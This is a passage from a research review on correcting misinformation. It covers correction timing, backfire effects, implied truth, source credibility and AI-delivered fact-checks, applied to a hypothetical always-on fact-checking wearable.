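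A reminder without the full fact-check can only help if people still have some memory of the correction, which favours the second explanation. Another result from Fazio and colleagues also favours it. Answering questions about a fact-check soon after reading it helped people remember the article a week later, but did not reduce their belief in the rumour any further. Wahlheim and colleagues' data can't settle the question, since someone who fails to recognise a correction may have lost the memory or just failed to retrieve it. This matters because a fact-checker has to state the fact again if the memory is lost, but a short prompt is enough if people only need help retrieving it.

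### Before, during or after the claim

The evidence on whether a correction should arrive as soon as possible is mixed. As the previous section noted, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when more time had passed since the misinformation, but they were comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. In the best-known experiments to vary timing directly, reported in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021), the earliest corrections were the least useful.

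In two nearly identical experiments, a total of 2,683 people read 36 headlines from social media, 18 of them true and from mainstream news outlets and 18 that Snopes had identified as fabrications. They rated each headline's accuracy from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). One group saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it immediately after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again, this time without tags.

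| When the tag appeared | Belief in false headlines a week later, compared with no tags | Misclassified headlines a week later, compared with no tags |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | 0.04 points higher (not significant) | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| During reading | 0.08 points lower | 8.6% fewer |
| After reading and rating | 0.12 points lower | 25.3% fewer |

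The percentages are relative. For example, if people who saw no tags misclassified 12 of the 36 headlines, people who saw tags during reading would misclassify about 11, and people who saw them afterwards would misclassify about nine.

Brashier and colleagues attribute the advantage of late tags to feedback. People who commit to an answer and then learn whether it was right tend to remember the feedback, especially if they were confident and wrong. A tag that comes first lets people dismiss the headline without taking in what is false about it. The advantage of late tags also counts against the idea that false beliefs persist because people refuse to revise them. If that were the reason, early tags should work better, since readers who know from the start that a headline is false have nothing to revise.

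The week's delay before the second rating matters because it gave people time to forget the correction. *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* tested a World Health Organization graphic against the mistaken belief that a hot bath raises body temperature, and found that it reduced the belief by similar amounts whether people saw it before or after the misinformation. But those ratings came from the first survey, so a difference in how well people remembered the correction had little time to emerge.

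The 25.3% figure is a poor forecast for a watch that flags only false claims, because the clear advantage of late tags came from true headlines. People believed these much more firmly a week later if a "true" tag had followed their rating. For false headlines alone, the difference between tags during reading and tags afterwards (0.08 against 0.12 points) was small enough to be chance.

Grady and colleagues' experiment is closer to such a watch because it gave warnings only about false headlines. Participants saw 15 headlines, three of them made up, and read a warning before, below or after each false one. Two weeks later, 418 participants rated the headlines again without warnings. Belief in the false headlines had returned to moderate levels in every group, and people again found those that suited their party more believable. The average participant judged 1.36 of the three to be true. Warnings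 before the headline worked slightly better than warnings below it, and about as well as warnings after it. Every group had received warnings, so we can't tell how much they were still helping, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a "false" alert works best when it comes afterwards.

Confirming true statements may be an underrated use of a fact-checker. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, showed people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Olympics and questioned them again after the Games. Fact-checks that confirmed true statements greatly improved accuracy ratings (d = 0.71 to 0.91), and the improvement lasted until the second survey. The gain might be smaller among friends, who presumably already believe most of what they tell each other.

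### Is an instant alert the same as an "after" tag?

An alert that arrives a few seconds after a remark seems comparable to the tag shown after the headline only if the listener used those seconds to judge whether the remark was true. Brashier and colleagues had every participant rate the headline before showing the tag, so everyone had a judgement for the tag to confirm or overturn. A person listening to a story about a neighbour's new car may not have considered whether the stated price is right. Brashier and colleagues expect the same problem on social media, where people who scroll without judging may gain less from a late tag.

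The latest corrections Brashier and colleagues tested were the "after" tags, which came immediately after the rating. The researchers suggest that a longer delay might work even better, because students sometimes learn more from delayed feedback on a test than from immediate feedback. It is unknown whether that applies to a false claim, which the listener may repeat to others in the meantime. The Fact-Nudger experiment doesn't help with this, because it measured belief only within the session.

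Correcting a falsehood quickly also doesn't remove every trace of it. In three experiments published in *Political Communication*, Thorson found that negative claims about a politician continued to affect people's attitudes even when a correction followed immediately and people accepted that the claims were false. Thorson calls these effects "belief echoes". Chae and colleagues found no lasting echoes in their panels, so the echoes may fade too. A prompt correction from a watch might therefore fix a false belief about a colleague but still leave some of the bad impression, at least for a while.

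### Corrections that arrive while people are busy

Reading headlines at a computer takes little effort, but someone in a conversation is following the speaker and working out a reply. *Listening to Misinformation while Driving* (Sanderson, Bowden and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing corrections under that kind of pressure. Participants sat in a driving simulator and heard either one correction of a claim or several. Some also had to do arithmetic while the corrections played.

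In a study where people heard corrections while driving, doing arithmetic at the same time made the corrections less effective, and a single correction heard during the arithmetic had no effect. Several corrections worked better than one. The finding is particularly relevant to an always-on fact-checker because the corrections were spoken and the listeners were doing something else. But driving while doing arithmetic may be more demanding than chatting over lunch, and a line of text on a watch stays visible for longer than a spoken sentence. The study shows that a correction can fail when people are distracted, but not how often this would happen in ordinary conversation.

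An instant alert therefore arrives while the topic is fresh, but also when the listener is probably deciding what to say next. It may work about as well as the short corrections in the headline experiments if they read it properly, but Sanderson and colleagues' result suggests that it may do nothing if they only glance at it.

### Alerts, summaries and reminders

An immediate alert makes most sense when the listener is about to act. The person with the nut allergy has to decide about the chocolate within seconds, so it doesn't matter if the correction fades by next week or if a later one would have been easier to remember. The same applies to a wrong train time or a bad price in a negotiation.

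A single buzz is a weak correction for claims that people will use later, such as the one about the medicine. A short correction of a familiar falsehood would lower belief by an estimated 0 to 15 points out of 100 (see the previous section). If 40% of that reduction lasted two weeks, the listener's belief would then be 0 to 6 points lower than without the correction.

A summary after the conversation would avoid the distraction and have room to give both the false claim and the right fact, the format whose effect lasted longest in Wahlheim and colleagues' experiments. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-tracking study of university students, false information had less influence on later answers when the correction repeated it, and such reminders were associated with faster reading.

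The summary could also ask the wearer to judge each claim before revealing the verdict, as in Brashier and colleagues' experiment. It could confirm a few true claims too, without interrupting anyone. All of this is extrapolation, since none of these experiments tested a summary of a conversation. People may not open a summary, and it would come too late if the wearer had already passed the claim on.

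Later reminders have more direct support, though it comes from two claims about presidential candidates. The unprompted effect weakened after about five to seven days, so a sensible first guess is to send a reminder within the first week. Chae and colleagues' results suggest it can be as short as a question about whether the claim was accurate. Anyone who has forgotten the answer would also need the fact, so the reminder could give the answer below the question.

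A watch that flagged three false claims a day would soon have about 40 corrections from the past fortnight to refresh, most of them about things the wearer has no reason to remember, such as the neighbour's car. It would have to limit reminders to the few claims that could affect a later decision. The claim about the medicine is one of these, and the reminder would ideally come on the morning of the grandmother's appointment.

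## Do corrections backfire, or weaken belief in true claims?

The summaries and reminders described above would repeat false claims in order to correct them. Researchers worried for years that such repetition could make the claims more believable, and that people would hold a belief more firmly after someone challenged it. Either outcome would be a backfire effect, in which correcting a false claim increases belief in it. Large experiments have since found very little sign of one. There is better evidence for two milder side effects on claims the correction doesn't mention. People may trust whatever a checker leaves unflagged, or they may become more doubtful of everything, including what is true.

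### Do corrections harden the beliefs people care about?

According to the theory of the worldview backfire effect, a correction that threatens someone's identity leads them to think up counterarguments, and they end up believing the false claim more strongly. The idea became famous through experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. Students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles, including one about the Iraq war. Some students' version of that article also debunked the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the US invasion. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Among everyone else, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

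The Iraq result rests on only 33 conservatives and would have disappeared if about five of them had answered differently. Nyhan and Reifler found a similar jump, among 60 conservatives, for the claim that George W. Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Their other three experiments showed no backfire overall, though in one of them, a 2006 repeat of the Iraq test, only the conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem seemed to react that way. Nyhan (2021) recalls in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that news coverage dropped these qualifications. ABC News told its audience that facts contradicting people's beliefs are "either ignored or twisted to support our positions".

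Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who later worked on the ten-country vaccine study, looked for the backfire effect on important ideological issues, where it should have been easiest to find. In five experiments with more than 10,000 people, they corrected claims on 52 such issues, and none of the corrections backfired. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) call this the largest failure to reproduce the effect up to that time.

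In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) describe showing 1,776 Americans four false and four true statements that Donald Trump had made during his campaign, including the false claim that vaccines cause autism. The study, run in November 2015, then explained which statements were true and which were false. Trump's supporters had an obvious reason to resist the corrections, but they believed the false statements less after reading them. They were no less inclined to vote for him.

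Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest that chance results in subgroups explain why small experiments found backfires and large ones didn't. Worldview backfires have appeared almost only in subgroups, and the subgroup changes from study to study. One study found a backfire among Republicans with a strong interest in politics, another among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, and a third among people who were very worried about vaccine side effects. Anyone who examines enough subgroups will eventually find one whose beliefs moved the wrong way by chance. When a different researcher repeated the side-effects experiment with the same method and materials, there was no backfire.

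How researchers measured belief also matters. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' review, 81% of the backfires came from experiments that measured belief with a single question. Backfires appeared in 37% of results based on one question, but only 8% of those based on several.

A single survey question measures belief imprecisely, and the error can look like a backfire. Suppose someone usually rates their belief in a claim at about 3 out of 10 but happens to answer 1 on the day of the survey. Their next answer will probably be higher whether or not they see a correction. If researchers show a correction between the two answers, and then look only at people who began with low ratings, the correction will seem to have raised their belief. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Horne and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 2015 experiment on attitudes to vaccines with 315 adults. The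 people who had been most favourable to vaccines became less favourable afterwards, which the researchers attributed to regression to the mean, while the least favourable people improved the most.

Nyhan now considers backfire effects "extremely rare in practice." He blames other causes when false beliefs survive years of debunking, though that survival can look like backfire. Corrections fade and often don't reach the people who believe the false claim, and politicians keep repeating it. The share of Americans who believed that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released a birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

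So an always-on fact-checker has little reason to avoid political claims for fear of entrenching them. But Nyhan points out that people who accept an unwelcome fact often protect their political views in other ways, such as by blaming someone else for it or doubting the information. A wearer might therefore accept a correction but trust the watch a little less. These experiments also measured people's private survey answers, and someone whom a device corrects in front of friends may defend the claim aloud whether or not they still believe it.

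### Does repeating a false claim make it feel true?

The familiarity backfire effect would work through memory, regardless of people's politics. People tend to find a statement more believable if they have come across it before, whether it is true or false. Psychologists call this well-established tendency the illusory truth effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues give the example of a correction that says apricot seeds do not cure cancer. By mentioning apricot seeds and curing cancer together, the correction makes the link between them more familiar. If the reader later forgot the correction, as in the sleeper effect, only that familiarity would remain.

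The evidence that corrections backfire began with an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz about a flyer that listed "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts and felt less favourable towards the vaccine than people who hadn't seen the flyer. The manuscript led to widespread advice that corrections should avoid repeating the myth. When Cameron and colleagues later compared several formats, including the same flyer, the version with myths and facts worked best and a version with only facts worked worst.

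Pluviano and colleagues provided some of the best published evidence for the backfire effect. In their 2017 experiment with 120 people, a list of vaccine myths and facts appeared to strengthen false beliefs about vaccines a week later. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in the United Kingdom, asked seven questions about each belief, and added a group that saw ten myths, each labelled as a myth, without any facts. This group should have been the most likely to show a backfire, because it saw the myths repeated with almost no explanation. No group's false beliefs rose above those of a control group, or above its own earlier ratings, either immediately or after a week. The list of myths and facts reduced false beliefs.

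This supports the advice in the last two sections that an alert should restate the claim. Repetition may help because seeing the claim and the correction together makes people notice the conflict between them. But the two need to stay together. Swire-Thompson and colleagues warn against putting a myth in a headline and its correction in small print below, because many people read only the headline. Similarly, someone who glances at "Chocolate bars contain no nuts: false" on a watch may read only the first five words, so it is safer to put "False" first.

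### Correcting a claim the wearer never heard

Participants in the vaccine experiments had probably already heard some of the myths. An always-on fact-checker could easily correct a remark that the wearer missed, perhaps while talking to someone else. It could even correct a remark that nobody made, if the speech recogniser dropped a "not" from a true statement. The wearer would then first encounter the false claim in the alert. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, explain why familiarity is most worrying in this case. The first encounter adds more to a claim's familiarity than any later one, and a correction suggests that somebody believes the claim.

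In three experiments with 1,718 people, researchers tested whether fact-checks backfire when the claims are new to almost everyone. One of the true claims was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw only fact-checks, each a claim followed by the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", while others saw nothing. A week later, participants answered questions that indirectly measured whether they were relying on the claims. The first experiment, which was somewhat too small for its design, did show a backfire. The other two varied the delay and how mentally busy people were while reading. Together, the three experiments gave substantial evidence against a backfire.

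Autry and Duarte reached a different conclusion about corrections that deny something nobody has suggested. Their participants read a story that said, for example, that a car "was not blue" when nothing had suggested that it was. These readers were more likely to treat the car as blue than readers who had seen no mention of its colour. Autry and Duarte argued that earlier experiments missed the effect because a claim followed by "false" makes the purpose of the correction obvious. A bare denial takes more effort to understand, and that effort might fix the false idea in memory. However, the result came from a single story and was no longer statistically significant when they used a wider range of materials.

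Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, offer another explanation, that people assume a speaker mentions things for a reason, so a pointless denial makes them suspect there was something to deny. Prike and colleagues therefore wrote news reports in which a denial would sound natural. In one, FC Tokyo has left out winger Yasuto Tanaka, and the club's chairman says the reason was not a failed drug test.

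In their first experiment, 276 people read such reports and then answered open questions, including what had caused the event. Those who had read only the denial did not mention the false cause significantly more often than those who had read nothing about a cause. In the second, 604 people rated possible explanations, either immediately or a week later. The denial made people rely on the false cause less when they gave their ratings immediately (d = 0.48), but made no difference after a week (d = 0.04).

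The exception came when readers had reason to doubt the denial. Prike and colleagues had dropped the Tanaka story from their second experiment because they thought it invited scepticism. For their third experiment they chose stories that invited scepticism, and the evidence was mixed, with some signs of a backfire.

The risk is therefore greatest when a watch denies a claim about a person and the wearer doesn't trust the watch. Suppose the wearer was away at the bar and missed somebody saying that a colleague had been fired for stealing. An alert that the colleague did not steal anything would introduce the accusation, and a wearer who considered the watch unreliable might half believe the accusation. Even a wearer who believed the alert would learn that people were accusing the colleague. The watch should stay silent in this case, though it has no simple way to detect what the wearer heard.

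Corrections also seem to affect what people think others believe. In the Olympics study by Wack and colleagues, 606 people rated false claims about the 2024 Games about three weeks after seeing fact-checks of half of them. They rated the fact-checked claims as no more accurate than the others, so there was no backfire. But they estimated that 56 in 100 fellow citizens would believe a fact-checked claim, against 54 in 100 for the others. The difference was small and concentrated among the American participants, but a watch that buzzed every week about the same vaccine myth could lead its wearer to overestimate how many people believe it.

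Rare backfires on particular claims remain possible. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that when people's attention is divided, a correction could in theory make a false claim more familiar and so strengthen belief in it, although nobody had observed this when they wrote. Conversation routinely divides attention. In the driving experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, a single correction had no effect on listeners who were busy with arithmetic, which suggests that distraction is more likely to make a correction ineffective than to make it backfire.

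### When silence reads as approval

In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and three colleagues found that when they attached warnings to some false headlines, readers rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. This is called the implied truth effect. Readers infer that a headline without a warning has passed a check, even though nobody may have checked it.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer that an unflagged claim is more likely to be true. Suppose a fact-checker hears 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and flags 75% of the false claims it checks and 10% of the true ones. If it checks everything, 835 claims go unflagged and 25 of them are false, so the chance that an unflagged claim is false drops from 10% to 3%. If a filter sends only one claim in five for checking, chosen at random, 967 claims go unflagged and 85 of them are false, or about 9%. The wearer then learns almost nothing from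 the absence of a flag. The only difference the wearer would notice between the two systems is the number of buzzes.

Real designs are closer to the second system than an advertisement might suggest. The working Fact-Nudger ignores claims of little consequence, so it would not respond to a false one about Taylor Swift, and ClaimGate sometimes gives no verdict. A claim may also go unflagged because the microphone missed it or the filter classified it as small talk. The lack of a flag does not mean the claim is true in any of these cases.

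An always-on fact-checker probably invites this mistake more than other tools do. People don't expect Grok to have checked a post unless someone asked it to, but a device that is supposed to listen to everything gives its wearer a reason to think it has checked everything. The person with the nut allergy may have read the wrapper before owning a watch, but may not bother if a friend says the chocolate contains no nuts and the watch stays silent.

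No one has measured the implied truth effect in conversation, but there are reasons to expect it to be weaker there. Friends usually believe one another already, which leaves less room for belief to rise, and they may forget about a device that seldom buzzes. Readers of headlines from unfamiliar sources have much less information to judge by, so a missing label may influence them more.

### Growing doubtful of everything

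Corrections can also make people too suspicious. For *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but they also made people find accurate information less credible. In an *Author Correction* (2024), they added Meta's funding and one author's commercial affiliation to their competing interests. Meta owns Facebook, so it has a stake in how well fact-checking works.

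Lessons in spotting manipulation can have a similar effect. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) describes short videos that taught viewers to recognise manipulative techniques but sometimes left them worse at recognising harmless content. The videos were shown before any false claim and did not correct one. The effects were typically small, and one suggested explanation is that viewers became too alert to signs of manipulation.

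Fact-checks can make people doubt true information, as Hoes and colleagues found, and warning labels can make people trust whatever has no label, which is the implied truth effect. Both can happen to the same person in different settings. Pennycook and colleagues' readers saw headlines with and without warnings, so they could treat a missing warning as a sign that a headline was true. People who see some fact-checks and later read other information have no missing label to interpret, and learn only that falsehoods are common. An always-on fact-checker might therefore make its wearer too trusting while it is running and too doubtful when it is off, though this has not been tested.

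People already tend to doubt news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). They were also better at recognising that false news was false than that true news was true (d = 0.32). A tool that only flags falsehoods therefore targets the mistake people make less often, believing false news. This may not hold in everyday conversation, because people usually trust a friend more than an unfamiliar headline.

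Even a slight increase in doubt about true claims could cancel the benefit of corrections, because people presumably say many more true things than false ones. If 10 of 100 claims are false and alerts lower belief in each false claim by nine points on a 100-point scale, the total gain is 90 points. That nine-point drop is within the 0 to 15 points that earlier experiments suggest for a familiar falsehood. Losing one point of belief in each of the 90 true claims would cancel the gain. This calculation treats every claim as equally important, so it understates the value of alerts that prevent serious harm, such as a warning about nuts. Still, if an evaluation measures only belief in false claims, a general loss of trust could look like success.

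### Confirming what is true

Pennycook and colleagues found that labelling true headlines as "verified" countered the implied truth effect, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. Confirming true claims also helps with the problem that Pfänder and Altay identified, since it is aimed at people who doubt something accurate.

In the Olympics study, belief in true statements rose after fact-checks confirmed them. On a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), participants rated these statements 3.13 at first and 2.20 after the Games, while new true statements scored 3.40. Repetition might explain part of this improvement, but Wack and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of confirmation because no group saw the same true statements twice without a fact-check. Brashier and colleagues did include a control group that read and rated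 the same headlines without tags, and late "true" tags had a lasting benefit even compared with that group.

Existing fact-checking systems rarely confirm that a claim is true, as Wack and Warren (2026) document in *Fact-check?*. Across 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". In X's Community Notes programme, users write notes on one another's posts. Contributors can mark a post as not misleading, but the programme's rules prevent X from showing those notes publicly. In a sample of posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok about, contributors had written 2,981 such notes, and X showed none of them.

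One likely reason is that professional fact-checkers choose which claims to check. The mix of verdicts is different when people request the checks. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, gave a verdict of true in 73.7% of its checks, and Grok rated about half of the doubted posts true. On-request checking therefore produces confirmations without being designed to, while an always-on system that buzzes only for falsehoods produces none.

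The table compares an always-on system that flags only falsehoods with one that also shows a quiet mark, without vibrating, for claims its evidence supports.

| What happened to the remark | The system flags falsehoods only | The system also confirms true claims |
|---|---|---|
| The system checked it and found it false | Vibration | Vibration |
| The system checked it and found it true | Nothing | A mark: "supported" |
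| The system checked it but the evidence didn't settle it | Nothing | A mark: "not settled" |
| The system never checked it or misheard it | Nothing | Usually nothing |

In the left-hand design, a wearer who sees nothing cannot tell which of three very different situations applies. In the right-hand design, seeing nothing means that the system has no verdict, which is much closer to the truth. Confirmations might also make the device more pleasant to use. Wack and Warren cite a four-country experiment by Aruguete and colleagues in which people were more willing to engage with a correction if it confirmed a true statement than if it refuted a false one. An alert could therefore read "True: many chocolate bars contain nuts", though it would need to make clear which remark it was answering. People's greater willingness to engage with confirmations does not show that they are more likely to believe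 them.

Confirming claims has drawbacks too. In the example with 1,000 claims, a system that checked everything would show 165 flags and 835 "supported" marks, so many that the marks would have to stay on the screen or wait for a summary. Of those marks, 25 would be on false claims. Under the left-hand design, the same 25 claims would get no mark, which may raise belief in them slightly, but an explicit mark would probably raise it more. If the watch marked the remark about the chocolate "supported", the person with the allergy would have a stronger reason to eat it than if the watch had done nothing. A "supported" mark on a claim like that needs stronger evidence than one on a claim about Taylor Swift.

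## Does it matter who makes the correction?

Whether a wearer accepts an alert depends partly on who seems to be behind it. In some laboratory experiments, people responded to correctors they considered honest and ignored those they considered only expert. But warning labels reduce belief in false headlines even among people who distrust the fact-checkers behind them, and an AI can correct people about as effectively as professionals do. An AI was about a quarter less persuasive, though, when people thought it favoured the other party.

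### Honesty and expertise

Psychologists divide a source's credibility into expertise, the ability to be correct, and trustworthiness, the willingness to say what one believes to be correct. A mining company's chemist may know what killed the fish in a nearby river but have a reason to lie about it, while an honest passer-by may have no idea.

Guillory and Geraci (2013), in *Correcting erroneous inferences in memory*, tested the effects of a source's trustworthiness and expertise separately. Participants read that a politician had taken a bribe and then read a retraction. When the retraction came from someone both trustworthy and expert, they relied less on the bribe story in answering later questions about the events. Trustworthiness alone had the same effect, but expertise alone did not.

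Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, doubted that this was a fair test of expertise. One of the "low-expertise" sources was the wife of the politician's rival, while the "high-expertise" sources included the politician and the politician's campaign manager. These people differed in how close they were to the events, not in training or skill, and all of them had an interest in the answer.

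Ecker and Antonio chose sources whose expertise and honesty other people had already rated. In their first experiment, 53 students read short news reports, including one that blamed a mining company for dead fish in a river. A named person later denied the stated cause. The researchers then scored, from 0 to 10, how much each student still relied on that explanation.

| Who denied the false cause | Reliance on it afterwards |
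|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.31 |
| Someone with low expertise and low trustworthiness | 5.04 |
| Someone with high expertise and low trustworthiness | 5.19 |
| Someone with low expertise and high trustworthiness | 4.37 |
| Someone with high expertise and high trustworthiness | 4.33 |
| The highest-rated source on both | 4.55 |

Denials from trustworthy people lowered reliance on the misinformation by about one point. Denials from untrustworthy people made no detectable difference, even when those people were experts. Ecker and Antonio suggest that people who doubt a retraction usually suspect a cover-up rather than an honest mistake, so they look for signs of honesty.

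Their second experiment, with 68 students, did not confirm the result. Denials had no benefit, whether or not the source was trustworthy. This time the students rated the credibility of every message as they read it, which may have made them sceptical of everything. People can believe a correction and still reason as if the false claim were true. Even students who gave a trustworthy person's denial the highest credibility rating scored 4.83 for reliance on the false cause, compared with 3.13 when the report had never mentioned it.

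Other evidence is mixed too. Ecker and Antonio note that Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found no significant effect of the corrector's credibility. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, participants who had not been trained to resist misinformation believed a false claim more than its retraction, whether an expert or a trustworthy source made the retraction. It is plausible that honesty matters more than expertise, but the evidence for this comes from a few small experiments with invented stories.

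People may also need to know who the corrector is before they read the correction. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people a news report in which the sources were either respected journalists or bloggers with little credibility. The more credible corrector had more influence when participants learned who each source was just before reading its statement, but not when they learned this only afterwards.

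A wearer knows in advance that an alert comes from the watch, but not what evidence supports it. If Hey and colleagues' result carries over, a citation that the wearer must tap to see would come too late to help much. An alert could instead begin "Food regulator: false", followed by the fact about chocolate bars. Hey and colleagues also report that in their earlier experiments the credibility of the original speaker mattered about as much as the corrector's, so an alert should be less effective when it contradicts a trusted friend.

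### Labels from people one distrusts

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to judge true and false news posts with either no labels or warnings on most of the false posts.

On average, fact-checking labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024), a summary by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. If people would otherwise rate their belief in a false post at 40 out of 100, a label would lower that rating by about 11 points on average, and by about five among people with low trust.

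Distrust thus seems to halve the effect on belief without removing it, whereas corrections from Ecker and Antonio's untrustworthy sources had no effect. This is probably because some of those sources had a motive to lie about the case at hand, such as a mine employee denying that the mine caused pollution. Someone who dislikes fact-checkers in general may see no reason for them to lie about a particular headline. Martel and Rand similarly suggest, according to The Psychologist, that people can believe one label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers as a group. They also suggest that people worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it. Likewise, a wearer who half believes a rumour may not want to repeat it in conversation after an alert.

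### Friends, strangers, experts and algorithms

Mosleh (2025) describes experiments on Twitter and in surveys in which people were more likely to engage with a correction from someone they had even a slight connection with, such as a follow or a like. Sharing a political party did not have this effect on its own. However, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, users seem more likely to respond to anyone who follows them, whether or not the message is a correction. The extra replies may therefore be politeness, and they do not show that anyone changed their mind.

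Newswise's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news* comes closer to measuring acceptance. Twitter users were less willing to accept corrections of political rumours than of other rumours, but they were more willing if the correction came from a follower. Drew Margolin, one of the researchers, suggests that people may take a friend's warning as a sign that the rumour will hurt a shared cause, and a stranger's complaint as a sign that the rumour is working.

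Strangers are less effective than experts at correcting false beliefs. The Institute for Public Relations' *Using expert sources to correct health misinformation in social media* concludes that one correction from a random user will probably not change beliefs, although several might. Experts' corrections worked without this support, and adding corrections from random users seemed to weaken them slightly. This fits the small effects of short Facebook comments described earlier.

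AI does surprisingly well in these comparisons. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested warnings on 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter, who each saw eight posts, four of them false. The warnings on the false posts came from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool, depending on the group, and a control group saw none. Every kind of warning reduced trust in the false posts. The AI warnings worked slightly better than the rest, but only among people who distrust news organisations.

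Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found a similar pattern in people's behavior. In the experiment, 1,450 Republicans saw invented posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced reactions, reposts and comments on false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. Overall, though, labels lowered engagement by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Hegemann measured engagement, and people may stop reposting a claim they still believe.

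Both researchers had to explain conflicting results from earlier experiments. In a 2020 study that both discuss, warnings from fact-checkers worked better than warnings from AI, and AI warnings made Republicans more likely to share false stories. People's idea of "AI" may have changed since then. Hegemann suggests that Republicans now see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. If so, always-on AI fact-checking could reach people who ignore professional fact-checkers, but only while they consider AI neutral.

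### Talking people out of a belief

The best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from long written exchanges. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, knowing it was an AI. The researchers had given the model each person's reasons and instructed it to argue against the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model.

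The exchanges had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27.4% of participants no longer leaned towards believing their theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. Together these amount to a fall of about 20%. Belief in the first study had not rebounded significantly after ten days or two months, whereas the corrections in earlier sections had typically lost more than half of their effect within two weeks.

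People with more trust in AI and in institutions changed their minds more, but estimates of the change among people with minimal trust in AI still ranged from about 7 to 14 points.

Later experiments tested the method on beliefs more closely tied to identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Exchanges with an AI that answered each person's own claims reduced that person's confidence in those claims, and the strongest believers changed most. Adapting the arguments to people's values worked no better than adapting the information.

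Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Belief fell 13.1 points more among people who discussed their theory with the AI than in a control group, though the effect was smaller among the most conspiratorial participants. After about a month, 49% of the initial effect remained, mostly because belief in the control group had also fallen. Among people who had discussed their theory with the AI, average belief went from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 right after it and 70.3 a month later.

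### Eight minutes against one line

Rabb and colleagues also gave some participants only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. This is the closest any of these experiments came to a one-line alert. The full exchange lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement, so the statement alone lowered belief by only about four points. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that their exchanges did better than simply telling people the claim was wrong.

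The comparison slightly understates the watch, since an alert that says many chocolate bars contain nuts at least gives the right fact and doesn't accuse the reader of believing something dangerous. But in the exchanges, unlike in a one-line alert, the model could answer the reasons each person had typed, and those reasons varied enormously. Among people who believed the Great Replacement theory, which alleges a plot to replace white populations, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant. A watch may pick up the speaker's reasons for a claim, but it has no information about why the wearer finds the claim convincing.

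The participants also spent eight minutes on one belief they already held, whereas an alert would usually concern something the wearer had only just heard. The two-month result is therefore very weak evidence of how long an alert's effect would last. It better supports letting the wearer discuss a claim with the AI later if they care enough to, perhaps from the evening summary.

### When people know which AI it is

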